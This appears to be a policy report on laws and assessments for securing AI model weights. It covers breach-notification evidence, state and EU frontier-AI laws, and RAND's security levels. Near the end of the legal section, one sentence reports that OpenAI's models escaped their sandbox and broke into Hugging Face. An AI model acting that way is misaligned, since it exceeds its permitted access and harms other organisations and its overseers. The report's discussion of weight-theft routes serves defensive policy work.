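Three attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, since one failure in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The three investigations also tested different parts of the system, so they can't show whether it improved. They did show that serious weaknesses remained fifteen years after the first test. Theft reports and checks that licence holders had filled in their forms could not have revealed this.

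The tests also showed that the rules themselves were part of the problem. According to a letter from the chair of the NRC (2023), GAO's first recommendation in 2022 was that the commission immediately strengthen checks on category 3 sales. A seller could therefore have followed the existing rules and still supplied an impostor. An AI developer runs a similar risk when it gives its weights to a deployer that may not be what it claims.

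Change was slow. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in January 2022 that they had started work on a stricter rule, which HSToday reported would take 18 months to two years. In October 2024, the NRC and GAO still disagreed about which harms to count, according to The Washington Times (2024). The NRC considered mainly early deaths and direct injuries from radiation, and judged its existing requirements adequate. GAO also counts evacuations and clean-up costs. GAO's *Security of Radioactive Materials* (2022) cites a 2019 hospital accident in which a small quantity of radioactive material led to costs of $150 million for one building alone.

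GAO has the better argument, because a dirty bomb would probably do most of its damage by making places unusable. The dispute also shows that a covert test cannot settle how much security is enough, since two agencies can agree that an investigator got through and still disagree about whether it matters.

### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

The evidence on personal data is better, because thefts of it are common and researchers can count cases of identity theft. In 2003 California became the first US state to require organisations to tell people when someone had gained unauthorised access to their data. Every other state had followed by 2018. Such laws might reduce identity theft by prompting victims to protect their accounts, or by pushing firms to secure data better so that they avoid an embarrassing announcement.

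*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%, using difference-in-differences on reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. Stricter laws, including those that allowed victims to sue, were no more effective than weaker ones.

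The paper describes this as a fall in identity theft from data breaches, but the data included identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets. In surveys and police files, firms were the source of between a quarter and a third of cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only those cases, a 6% fall in the total would mean that they prevented about a fifth of identity theft from breaches. That would be a large effect for notification letters, which 44% of identity-theft victims in one survey had ignored. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

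Later estimates are mostly lower. Bisogni and Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020) found a 2.5% reduction in identity theft, according to *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025), an evidence review by CNIL, the French data-protection regulator. Vaaler and Greenwood's *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) also found a fall between 2005 and 2010, but it disappeared when they extended the period to 2019.

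The laws may have stopped working as people grew tired of the letters, or comparing states may no longer have shown the laws' effect. A notification law protects the residents of the state that passes it, wherever the firm is based, so a national retailer had to comply with California's law from the start. If it improved its security, customers in every state benefited, and a state that passed its own law ten years later would see little further change.

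### What notifying a regulator may add

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effect of each provision separately, using data up to 2020. For every state that adopted a provision, he built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without the provision whose identity theft had followed the same path before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference in identity theft between the state and its synthetic control after adoption.

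| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Tell the people affected (the basic law) | 5.6% lower |
| Tell a state regulator | 9.6% lower |
| Tell credit-reporting agencies | 7.7% lower |
| Meet a fixed deadline | 9.3% lower |
| Victims may sue | 3.4% lower |
| Report the loss of encrypted data if the thief could also unlock it | 11.5% lower |
| Report even breaches that the firm considers low-risk | 4.9% higher |

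Notifying a regulator plausibly helps more than allowing lawsuits, because a regulator can investigate and reads notices that consumers throw away. The size of the effect is less plausible, because if a quarter to a third of identity theft comes from firms, a 9.6% fall in the total would mean preventing roughly a third of the cases that come from firms. States that require firms to notify a regulator may also have taken other steps against identity theft at about the same time.

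Kesari points out that the method depends on a close match before the law changed, and by his measure the match was poorest for the deadline rule. The last row of the table is probably the most useful for designing a law on weights. People may have missed important notices among the low-risk ones, although the low-risk notices may also have prompted more people to report identity theft.

### Whether disclosure or fines changed security spending

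Romanosky and colleagues warn that a disclosure law itself raises the number of recorded breaches, so breach counts may not show whether firms became more careful. Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019, but greater disclosure could have hidden a real improvement.

By contrast, Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that breaches fell significantly at firms that became subject to breach-notification laws. These firms were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Such laws tend to raise the number of recorded breaches, because firms must disclose some that would otherwise go unreported. The fall therefore deserves some weight, unless firms responded to the laws by looking less hard for breaches.

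The most direct evidence on precautions shows a very small change. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, tracked the web-server software of 213,810 companies and found that those with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. After California required firms to disclose breaches, firms based there used software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. By one of his estimates, the gain was about ten days, on software that was a year and a half old on average. Firms elsewhere with Californian customers had the same duty, so the comparison probably understates the law's effect. Firms may also have improved other parts of their security more.

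One reason for a weak response is that customers may not punish a firm that loses their data. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied the American retailer Home Depot, which disclosed in 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. They compared 188 of its shops that had a branch of its rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could switch only where they had an alternative. They found no fall in revenue, but the estimate is imprecise and would be consistent with a drop of up to about 16%. The figures for customer visits rule out a fall of more than about 5%.

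Investors react only briefly to data breaches. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a breach and soon recovered. They also note that the retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million, or less than $4 a record, after a breach of more than 47 million customer records. A year later its quarterly profit was up by 47%.

Large fines might have more influence. Authorities imposed about €1.2 billion in fines in 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Breach notifications rose by 22% that year, to 443 a day. Firms may have become better at reporting or attackers more active, and many of the fines were for offences other than poor security, so the increase does not show that the fines failed.

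*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) found that US firms exposed to the GDPR became less likely to report a breach than other US firms, and invested more. The investment figure appears to cover investment in general, so it does not show that they spent more on security. Firms facing large fines have more reason not to disclose a breach, which could account for part of the fall in reports.

According to CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, the share of French firms with at least ten employees that had updated their security protocols in the past year rose from 14.2% in 2015 to 18.3% in 2019, the year after the regulation took effect, and then fell to 12.1% in 2022. CNIL takes this as a sign that the GDPR reduced underinvestment in security. At most, the figures suggest a temporary rise in updates around the time the regulation took effect, since the 2022 share was below the 2015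 share and there is no comparison with a country outside the GDPR's reach.

CNIL also uses an economic model to estimate how much firms underspend on security. In that model, a firm that would lose €400,000 in a breach should spend €60,000 on security if it counts only its own losses. If the breach would also cost outsiders twice as much as the firm, the best level of spending for society is about €177,000. None of the studies found a law that came close to tripling what firms spend. CNIL adds that nobody seems to have studied the effect of the GDPR's security standards, as opposed to its notification rules.

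### A standard that hospitals met and an audit that missed the point

Some laws let a firm stay silent about a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, which gives firms a reason to install encryption software. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) found that between 2005 and 2008, hospitals that adopted encryption had no fewer publicised data losses than others, and had more losses from insider fraud and missing equipment. Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may have become less careful once they thought the data was safe. In one case, a thief took a nurse's laptop from her car together with the username and password that unlocked the files.

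An auditor who checked only whether the hospitals had encryption would have recorded an improvement. Encryption could still have reduced harm, because the study counted losses of unreadable files along with readable ones, and losing unreadable files does less harm. But the result is consistent with Kesari's finding that identity theft was lower in states that made firms report the theft of encrypted data when the thief could unlock it. A law on weights that excused developers with encrypted files would likewise need an exception for thieves who can unlock them, since an insider may well have the key.

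HIPAA, a federal law, also requires hospitals and their contractors to secure patient records, and the health department must audit them periodically. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) examined the audits from 2016 to 2020. Auditors assessed 207 organisations, all in the first two years, and checked 8 of the 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned administrative security, and none concerned physical or technical protection. The inspector general accepted that the department had met its legal duty to audit, but found that its oversight of the audits was ineffective at improving cybersecurity.

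The number of breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022, largely because of hackers. Better audits might not have prevented this, but checking written policies gave the department little chance of finding out which hospitals a hacker could get into.

A 2013 change to the same law had a better result. It placed stricter duties on "business associates", the contractors that handle data for hospitals and insurers. Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) estimated that this prevented 180 breaches by August 2017, which could have affected nearly 18 million people. They measured reported breaches, so contractors would also appear to have improved if they had concealed more breaches. The finding still supports extending a duty to secure model weights to cloud companies and deployers, because it suggests that contractors respond when the law applies to them directly.

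### Inspection, standards, penalties and reporting compared

The three systems rely on different methods, and the evidence about them differs as much as the rules do.

| | Pathogens | Radioactive sources | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Frequent: 196 visits to 230 organisations in 2024 | By the NRC or a state | Rare: 207 health audits in five years |
| Standards | Stricter for Tier 1 | Stricter for larger quantities | Mostly general, such as "appropriate" security |
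| Penalties | Loss of registration, though none in 2024 | Fines or loss of licence | Fines and lawsuits |
| Reporting | Every theft, loss and release | National tracking of larger sources | Breaches, to victims and often to a regulator |
| Best evidence | Compliance and reported incidents | Results of covert tests | Identity theft, breaches and software updates |

The pathogen rules are the strictest of the three, but the evidence that they reduce harm is the weakest, mainly because the harm is so rare. The effects of personal data rules have been measured best and are small, but those rules are also the loosest, so frequent inspection might achieve more than these results suggest. A law on model weights would probably be as hard to evaluate as the pathogen rules.

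Opponents of security rules often say the rules produce paperwork instead of protection. The HIPAA audits largely fit that description, and the pathogen figures partly do, because eight of the nine losses in 2024 were errors in the records and laboratories spent time on each.

But some paperwork is useful. The government did not know who held dangerous pathogens until laboratories had to register, and a laboratory with poor records could not tell a clerical error from a theft. A developer could, with little effort, keep a similar list of every copy of a model's weights and the people able to read each one, which would give an inspector something to check. Records become a substitute for security when nobody compares them with what an organisation actually holds.

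Covert tests can compare security before and after a law takes effect, and a regulator could use them on organisations that hold model weights. Suppose hired testers could copy the weights at 40% of 30 such organisations before the law and at 20% afterwards. Two yearly rounds of tests before the law and two after it would probably be enough to distinguish the improvement from chance, whereas counting real thefts could take decades.

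## Legal texts: what the law now requires of those who hold model weights

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for securing their model weights and to follow it, but each developer decides how much security its plan provides. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires "adequate" protection. None of these laws makes a cloud company or deployer responsible for securing weights just because it stores a copy of them.

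### The same clause in three states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. In the text reproduced by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

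New York and Illinois copied this clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. That law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to register from January 2027 and to have a framework from January 2028.

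| Law | Who must protect weights | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Deadline for reporting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developers | Publish a security plan and follow it | $1 million per violation | 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured |
| New York | Large frontier developers | Publish a security plan and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 72 hours, with the same condition |
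| Illinois | Large frontier developers | Publish a security plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 72 hours, with the same condition |
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Five days under a voluntary code, with no need for an injury |

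In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

California's law does not define "unreleased", and the word could be read in two ways. It might cover any weights the developer has not published, including those of a commercial model that customers use through the developer's servers. Or it might cover only models not yet on the market, in which case the duty would end on launch day, when the model may be most attractive to thieves. The narrower reading has some support, because the law elsewhere requires developers to state a model's "release date", which seems to mean its launch date. A court would probably still prefer the broader reading, because judges must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. But a developer that licenses its weights to a few business customers could argue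 that it has released them.

### A promise the developer writes for itself

California's law requires precautions, since a large developer breaks it by not following its own framework, even if nobody has stolen anything. But according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

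Developers that make precise promises are therefore the easiest to penalize. Suppose one company promises that two employees will approve every copy of its weights, while another promises "controls appropriate to the risk". A single unapproved copy puts the first company in breach, but an attorney general would struggle to prove that the second had broken its promise. Lawyers reviewing a company's draft will probably notice that vague promises are harder to enforce.

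Publication could counteract this if customers, journalists and rival firms compared the plans and criticised vague ones. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework. However, developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity, often with good reason, because thieves can read the plans too. They must keep the full version for five years, but California does not require them to send it to a regulator. They can also weaken a plan, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

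New York's wording is slightly more demanding. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York is also setting up an office, funded by the developers, in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can make rules and could require developers to send it their frameworks. It could probably require more detail, but its powers do not clearly include setting a minimum level of security.

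### How New York gave up "reasonable" protection

The first version of New York's law was stronger than the amended one. It required large developers to have a safety and security protocol with "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version on 19 December 2025, after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the requirement with California's clause. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

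The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's original approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), written before the amendment. It argued that requiring reasonable protections would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards for companies.

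A developer could not escape a reasonableness standard by promising little. But nobody could be sure what the standard required until a court had ruled, and few courts have any experience with protecting weights. Published standards would reduce this uncertainty, because a court could compare a developer's security with them. New York's amendment made compliance simpler for companies that also operate in California, but it removed the only state requirement that the protections be adequate.

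The reduced penalties are very small for the companies they cover. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, because the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. In the economic model described earlier, a firm that considered only the fine would not spend $2 million a year to avoid a single violation, even if it were certain to be caught. The total could be much larger if a court treated every unprotected copy as a separate violation, but none of the state laws explains how to count violations.

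Victims get no new right to sue either. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their laws, and the California State Senate published a statement that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. All three laws leave existing claims such as negligence in place, and a victim might use a developer's published plan as evidence of the care it should have taken. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, such as the thief if the weights were stolen.

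### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It must report any material failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

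The audit should make it harder for a company to publish a good plan and ignore it. But it may not reveal that a plan is inadequate, because the auditor's main task is to check compliance with the law, which sets no minimum level of security. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer followed every part of a poor plan. The federal audits of hospitals' data security had a similar weakness.

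The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on payment by results removes the most direct incentive to produce a favourable report, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies or repeating some audits itself, but the Illinois law provides for neither.

### The European duty and the code behind it

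Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act has no revenue test, so a developer with little income can be covered.

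The European Commission's *Recital 115* gives some guidance on what "adequate" means. It mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself impose duties.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers may show that they comply with Article 55 by relying on such a code, as Prighter's *General-purpose AI models* explains, or by other means. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but the duty in the Act still applies to the company.

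The code's safety and security chapter (also available from the Future of Life Institute) requires a developer to first define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its protections should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take into account what the developer's models can do now and may soon be able to do. The developer then adopts either the measures listed in an appendix, such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

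A developer that does not expect a foreign intelligence service to attack it could set a security goal that excludes such attacks. But it would have to defend that choice to the EU's AI Office, which receives a report on each model before the model goes on the market. The report must describe the goal, the protections and how the protections meet the goal, and the developer may redact only what national security laws require. A regulator can therefore compare companies' security, which nobody can do under California's law.

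The code exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent misuse. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that the commitment will usually cover a leading model for less than a year. Developers may disagree about when the exemption begins, because a closed model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws. The code does not specify how to compare such models.

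The potential fines are much larger than in the United States. A company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which would justify substantial spending on security even if the chance of a fine was small.

### How strict these laws are

Laws on model weights can be ranked from weakest to strongest by whether they require a company to publish a plan, take reasonable care, or meet a specified standard that someone audits. California's law and New York's amended law are at the weak end, and New York's original version was in the middle. Illinois's law and the European code are harder to place. Illinois requires an audit but sets no standard to audit against. The European code sets out detailed measures but requires outside security reviews only when a company's own expertise is inadequate.

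Combining the European list with Illinois's audits would be stronger than either alone. An auditor with the list could check whether a developer kept an accurate register of its copies. An auditor in Illinois can do this only if the developer's own plan mentions a register.

Gun-storage laws differ mainly in which event makes the owner liable. In Massachusetts, an owner breaks the law by leaving a gun unlocked, whether or not a child finds it. All the AI laws seem strict in the same way, because a developer can break them before anybody steals its weights. But Massachusetts specifies the precaution, while the state AI laws are more like a rule that gun owners must write a storage plan and follow it, even if the plan allows them to leave guns unlocked.

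Their reporting rules resemble the narrowest child access prevention laws, which apply only after a child has used the gun.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

In all three states, a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone, so a developer that discovers an intruder has copied its best model may not have to tell the state. The laws also require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life, but this applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Read literally, the laws do not require a developer to tell the police about the theft of a model that could help make a weapon until the theft has killed or injured someone.

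A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This applies only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a gang stole a model and used it to defraud banks of $2 billion, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft or the fraud, as long as nobody was injured and the gang directed the model at every step.

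SB 53's whistleblower rules use a broader definition that includes thefts leading to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but not what the company must report.

Few organisations hold the weights of leading closed models, so a rule that made them report every confirmed theft would produce very few reports, and hardly any would be trivial. This weakens one argument for a narrower rule, which is that the data-breach laws that made firms report even low-risk breaches did worst in Kesari's study.

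Signatories to the European code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of their systems, within five days of learning that their model was involved. California's SB 53 has narrower reach because of how it defines its terms. OpenAI did not have to report under that law when its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

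### Holders that the laws miss

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. California and Illinois define the term in much the same way, so companies that only deploy or host a model have no duty under these laws to secure their copies of the weights.

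A developer could fill this gap by contract. Its framework must address unauthorised transfers by outside parties, so it could refuse to give weights to any company that lacks adequate security. But the laws do not clearly require this, and a developer that wants a customer's business has a reason not to insist. The earlier example of ten holders shows how serious this gap could be.

Smaller developers are also largely exempt from the duty. A start-up could spend $1 billion on training and still not need a security plan if it had little revenue. New York's original law would have been more likely to cover such a company, because it defined large developers by computing instead of revenue, according to Morrison Foerster. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, so a small one could not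 be fined under them for failing to report.

The amendment also dropped a provision on distillation, a technique for transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that the first version covered some distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the process. A distilled model may now fall outside the law because its training used too little computing power, even if it is nearly as capable as the original. Its smaller file would also be easier to steal unnoticed.

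New York's law exempts universities in the state when they do academic research, and its definition of a "person" excludes government bodies. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

These laws cover foreign developers in some circumstances. New York's law applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a Chinese company that sells access there should comply. The state's attorney general may have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States. The EU's rules also apply to foreign companies that put models on the European market. A foreign developer that keeps its model within its own country is outside all these laws, although somebody could steal its weights and use them anywhere.

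New York and Illinois will each keep a register of large developers and fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file the required statement. The registers will list companies and their contacts, but not who else has a copy of their weights, so they will be much less useful than the federal register of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

### Federal export controls

Federal criminal law punishes people who steal trade secrets or break into computers, but Congress does not appear to have passed a general law requiring AI developers to secure their weights. The federal government came closest with an export rule that never took full effect.

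In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on the export of weights from closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also set security conditions for storing weights abroad in some cases. It did not control published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

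An export rule is of limited use against theft because it punishes a company for sending weights to the wrong place, and a company that suffers a break-in has not chosen to send anything. The rule might still have reduced theft by limiting the number of copies stored abroad and setting conditions for some of them. It would have covered foreign data centres, which the state laws reach only through the developer's own plan. The department withdrew the rule before anyone could measure its effects.

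### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have penalised a developer for failing to protect weights. This is unsurprising, because California's law is less than a year old and those in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start only a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The lack of penalties is therefore not evidence that companies are complying or that regulators are lax.

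Regulators in California may also find it hard to discover a violation. Inspectors do not visit developers, and the state does not receive their unredacted plans. Employees are probably the best source of information. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they tell the attorney general about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by the company. Illinois offers similar protection, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

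Official statistics will provide little information about thefts of model weights. California must publish its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The California summary will combine incidents and omit companies' names, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. If the summary lists no thefts, there may have been none, companies may have failed to notice them, or the thefts may not have been counted because they injured nobody.

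Comparing states would not help much either. Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the US AI market. Because the same weight files serve customers in every state, California's law may already have changed security across the country, as may have happened with data-breach notification.

The state laws may not survive in their current form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states can also accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule instead of one made under their own, so a federal reporting standard could replace part of the state system without a court case.

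### Free speech and open publication

Some critics argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, limits how far the government can regulate weights. They rely mainly on cases about computer code. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

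Weights fit this reasoning less well, because a programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Defenders of the speech argument can reply that researchers share weights to communicate results, and that the numbers reflect many human choices about data and training. Even if a court accepted this, the government could regulate what weights do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

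The free-speech objection is much stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against a duty to prevent their theft. A developer that must secure its weights can still publish them whenever it chooses, and a thief who releases them is not exercising the developer's right to speak. California's clause covers only unreleased weights, and the European code's security commitment ends once the developer makes the weights available for download. The 2025 export rule also did not cover published weights.

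State laws may be more vulnerable to the objection that they force companies to publish statements about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a framework on catastrophic risk also forces it to take a position on a disputed subject. The state could answer that a description of who can copy a file is factual and much less controversial than a definition of hate speech. That answer seems strong for the clause on weights, but weaker for some of the other nine subjects. If a court did strike down the framework requirement, the duty to secure weights would end too, because the developer is only obliged to follow its own framework. A direct duty to take reasonable care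 would not depend on that requirement.

Security duties could also make open publication harder, because a laboratory that plans to publish its model must still pay to protect it until release. This could burden small and academic laboratories, but the revenue test in the American laws excludes most of them, and the European code lets developers increase protection in stages as a model becomes more capable. The code also exempts any model weaker than one already available for download.

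These laws hinder open publication less than open publication undermines their purpose, because a developer can end its duty to secure a model by giving the model to everyone, including the people who might have stolen it. Supporters of open models can fairly reply that publication, unlike theft, lets researchers and businesses use the model and defenders study it. The developer can also test the model before releasing it, and under the European code it must first judge the risks acceptable. But these benefits and checks don't help if the published model turns out to be dangerous.

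## Security assessments: what developers and deployers could protect against

A law that requires "adequate" security needs a way to measure a company's security. The usual scale, from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, rates a company's defences by the strongest attackers they should stop. Known methods can probably keep out amateurs and most criminals. Experts disagree about whether any company could keep out a determined intelligence service. Most of what the public knows about developers' security comes from the developers themselves.

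### Five classes of attacker

RAND measured attackers' operations by the people, time and money they involve. Each security level (SL) includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of protections added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, records of who opens sensitive files |
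| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
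| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no outside network connection |

RAND puts dishonest employees in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. A company at SL2 may therefore keep out a professional hacker and still lose its weights to one of its own engineers. RAND is more cautious about the top level, SL5, than about the lower ones, and defines it only as security that could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority state operations.

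### How RAND judged what attackers can do

RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories, including network intrusion, suppliers, physical access and the recruitment of insiders. Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They then saw draft scores, suggested changes and discussed them in workshops. RAND generally placed a protection at the lowest security level where the attackers scored above 1 on the route it guards against.

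A high score means that a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protections could probably complete one useful step towards the weights, not that the attacker would probably get them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND combined their opinions by judgement instead of calculating an average.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but agreed much less about states and about attack routes involving people, buildings or suppliers. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for states. National-security experts told RAND that the public never hears about most major state operations, so the scores may understate what states can do.

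The scores also date from 2024. In his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make poorly resourced attackers more capable, and he expects defenders to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers. If he is right, a small criminal group may already belong in a higher class of attacker than its budget suggests.

### A draft standard for the highest level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level into more detailed requirements. They published a first draft in March for a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from leading AI developers. The SL5 Task Force's web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families, covering areas such as access, staff, buildings and suppliers.

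Each control adds instructions to an entry in a security catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. Many organisations already use the catalogue, which should make the standard easier to adopt. But following the catalogue does not guarantee strong security. In a draft outline for AI systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) assumes only the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls. A law requiring developers to follow the catalogue would also have to specify which set of controls to use.

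The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore focuses on facilities, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. A company that discovers its new model is dangerous cannot redesign its chips or rebuild its data centre in time.

Under the draft, developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single facility, would hold the weights. Staff could enter the protected areas only in pairs or under escort, and the rooms would normally have no windows.

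A company could not serve the public over the internet from such a network. RAND also made an exception to full isolation for models serving customers, and said protecting them to SL5 would need more research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses AI internally to automate its research. Some models already stay inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a model it did not plan to release.

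### The main protections and their costs

Keeping fewer copies of the weights is the easiest protection. RAND recommends holding every copy on a small number of monitored systems, because a company cannot control copies it has lost track of. Reducing the number of people with access is harder. Some of RAND's experts said weights could not be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights would make restricting access less of a hindrance to their work.

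Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the company serves 10,000 users at once, each receiving 400 bytes of text a second. The service sends out 4 megabytes a second, which adds up to the size of the weights in about six days. If an isolated research system could send out only 10 kilobytes a second, moving the same file would take more than six years.

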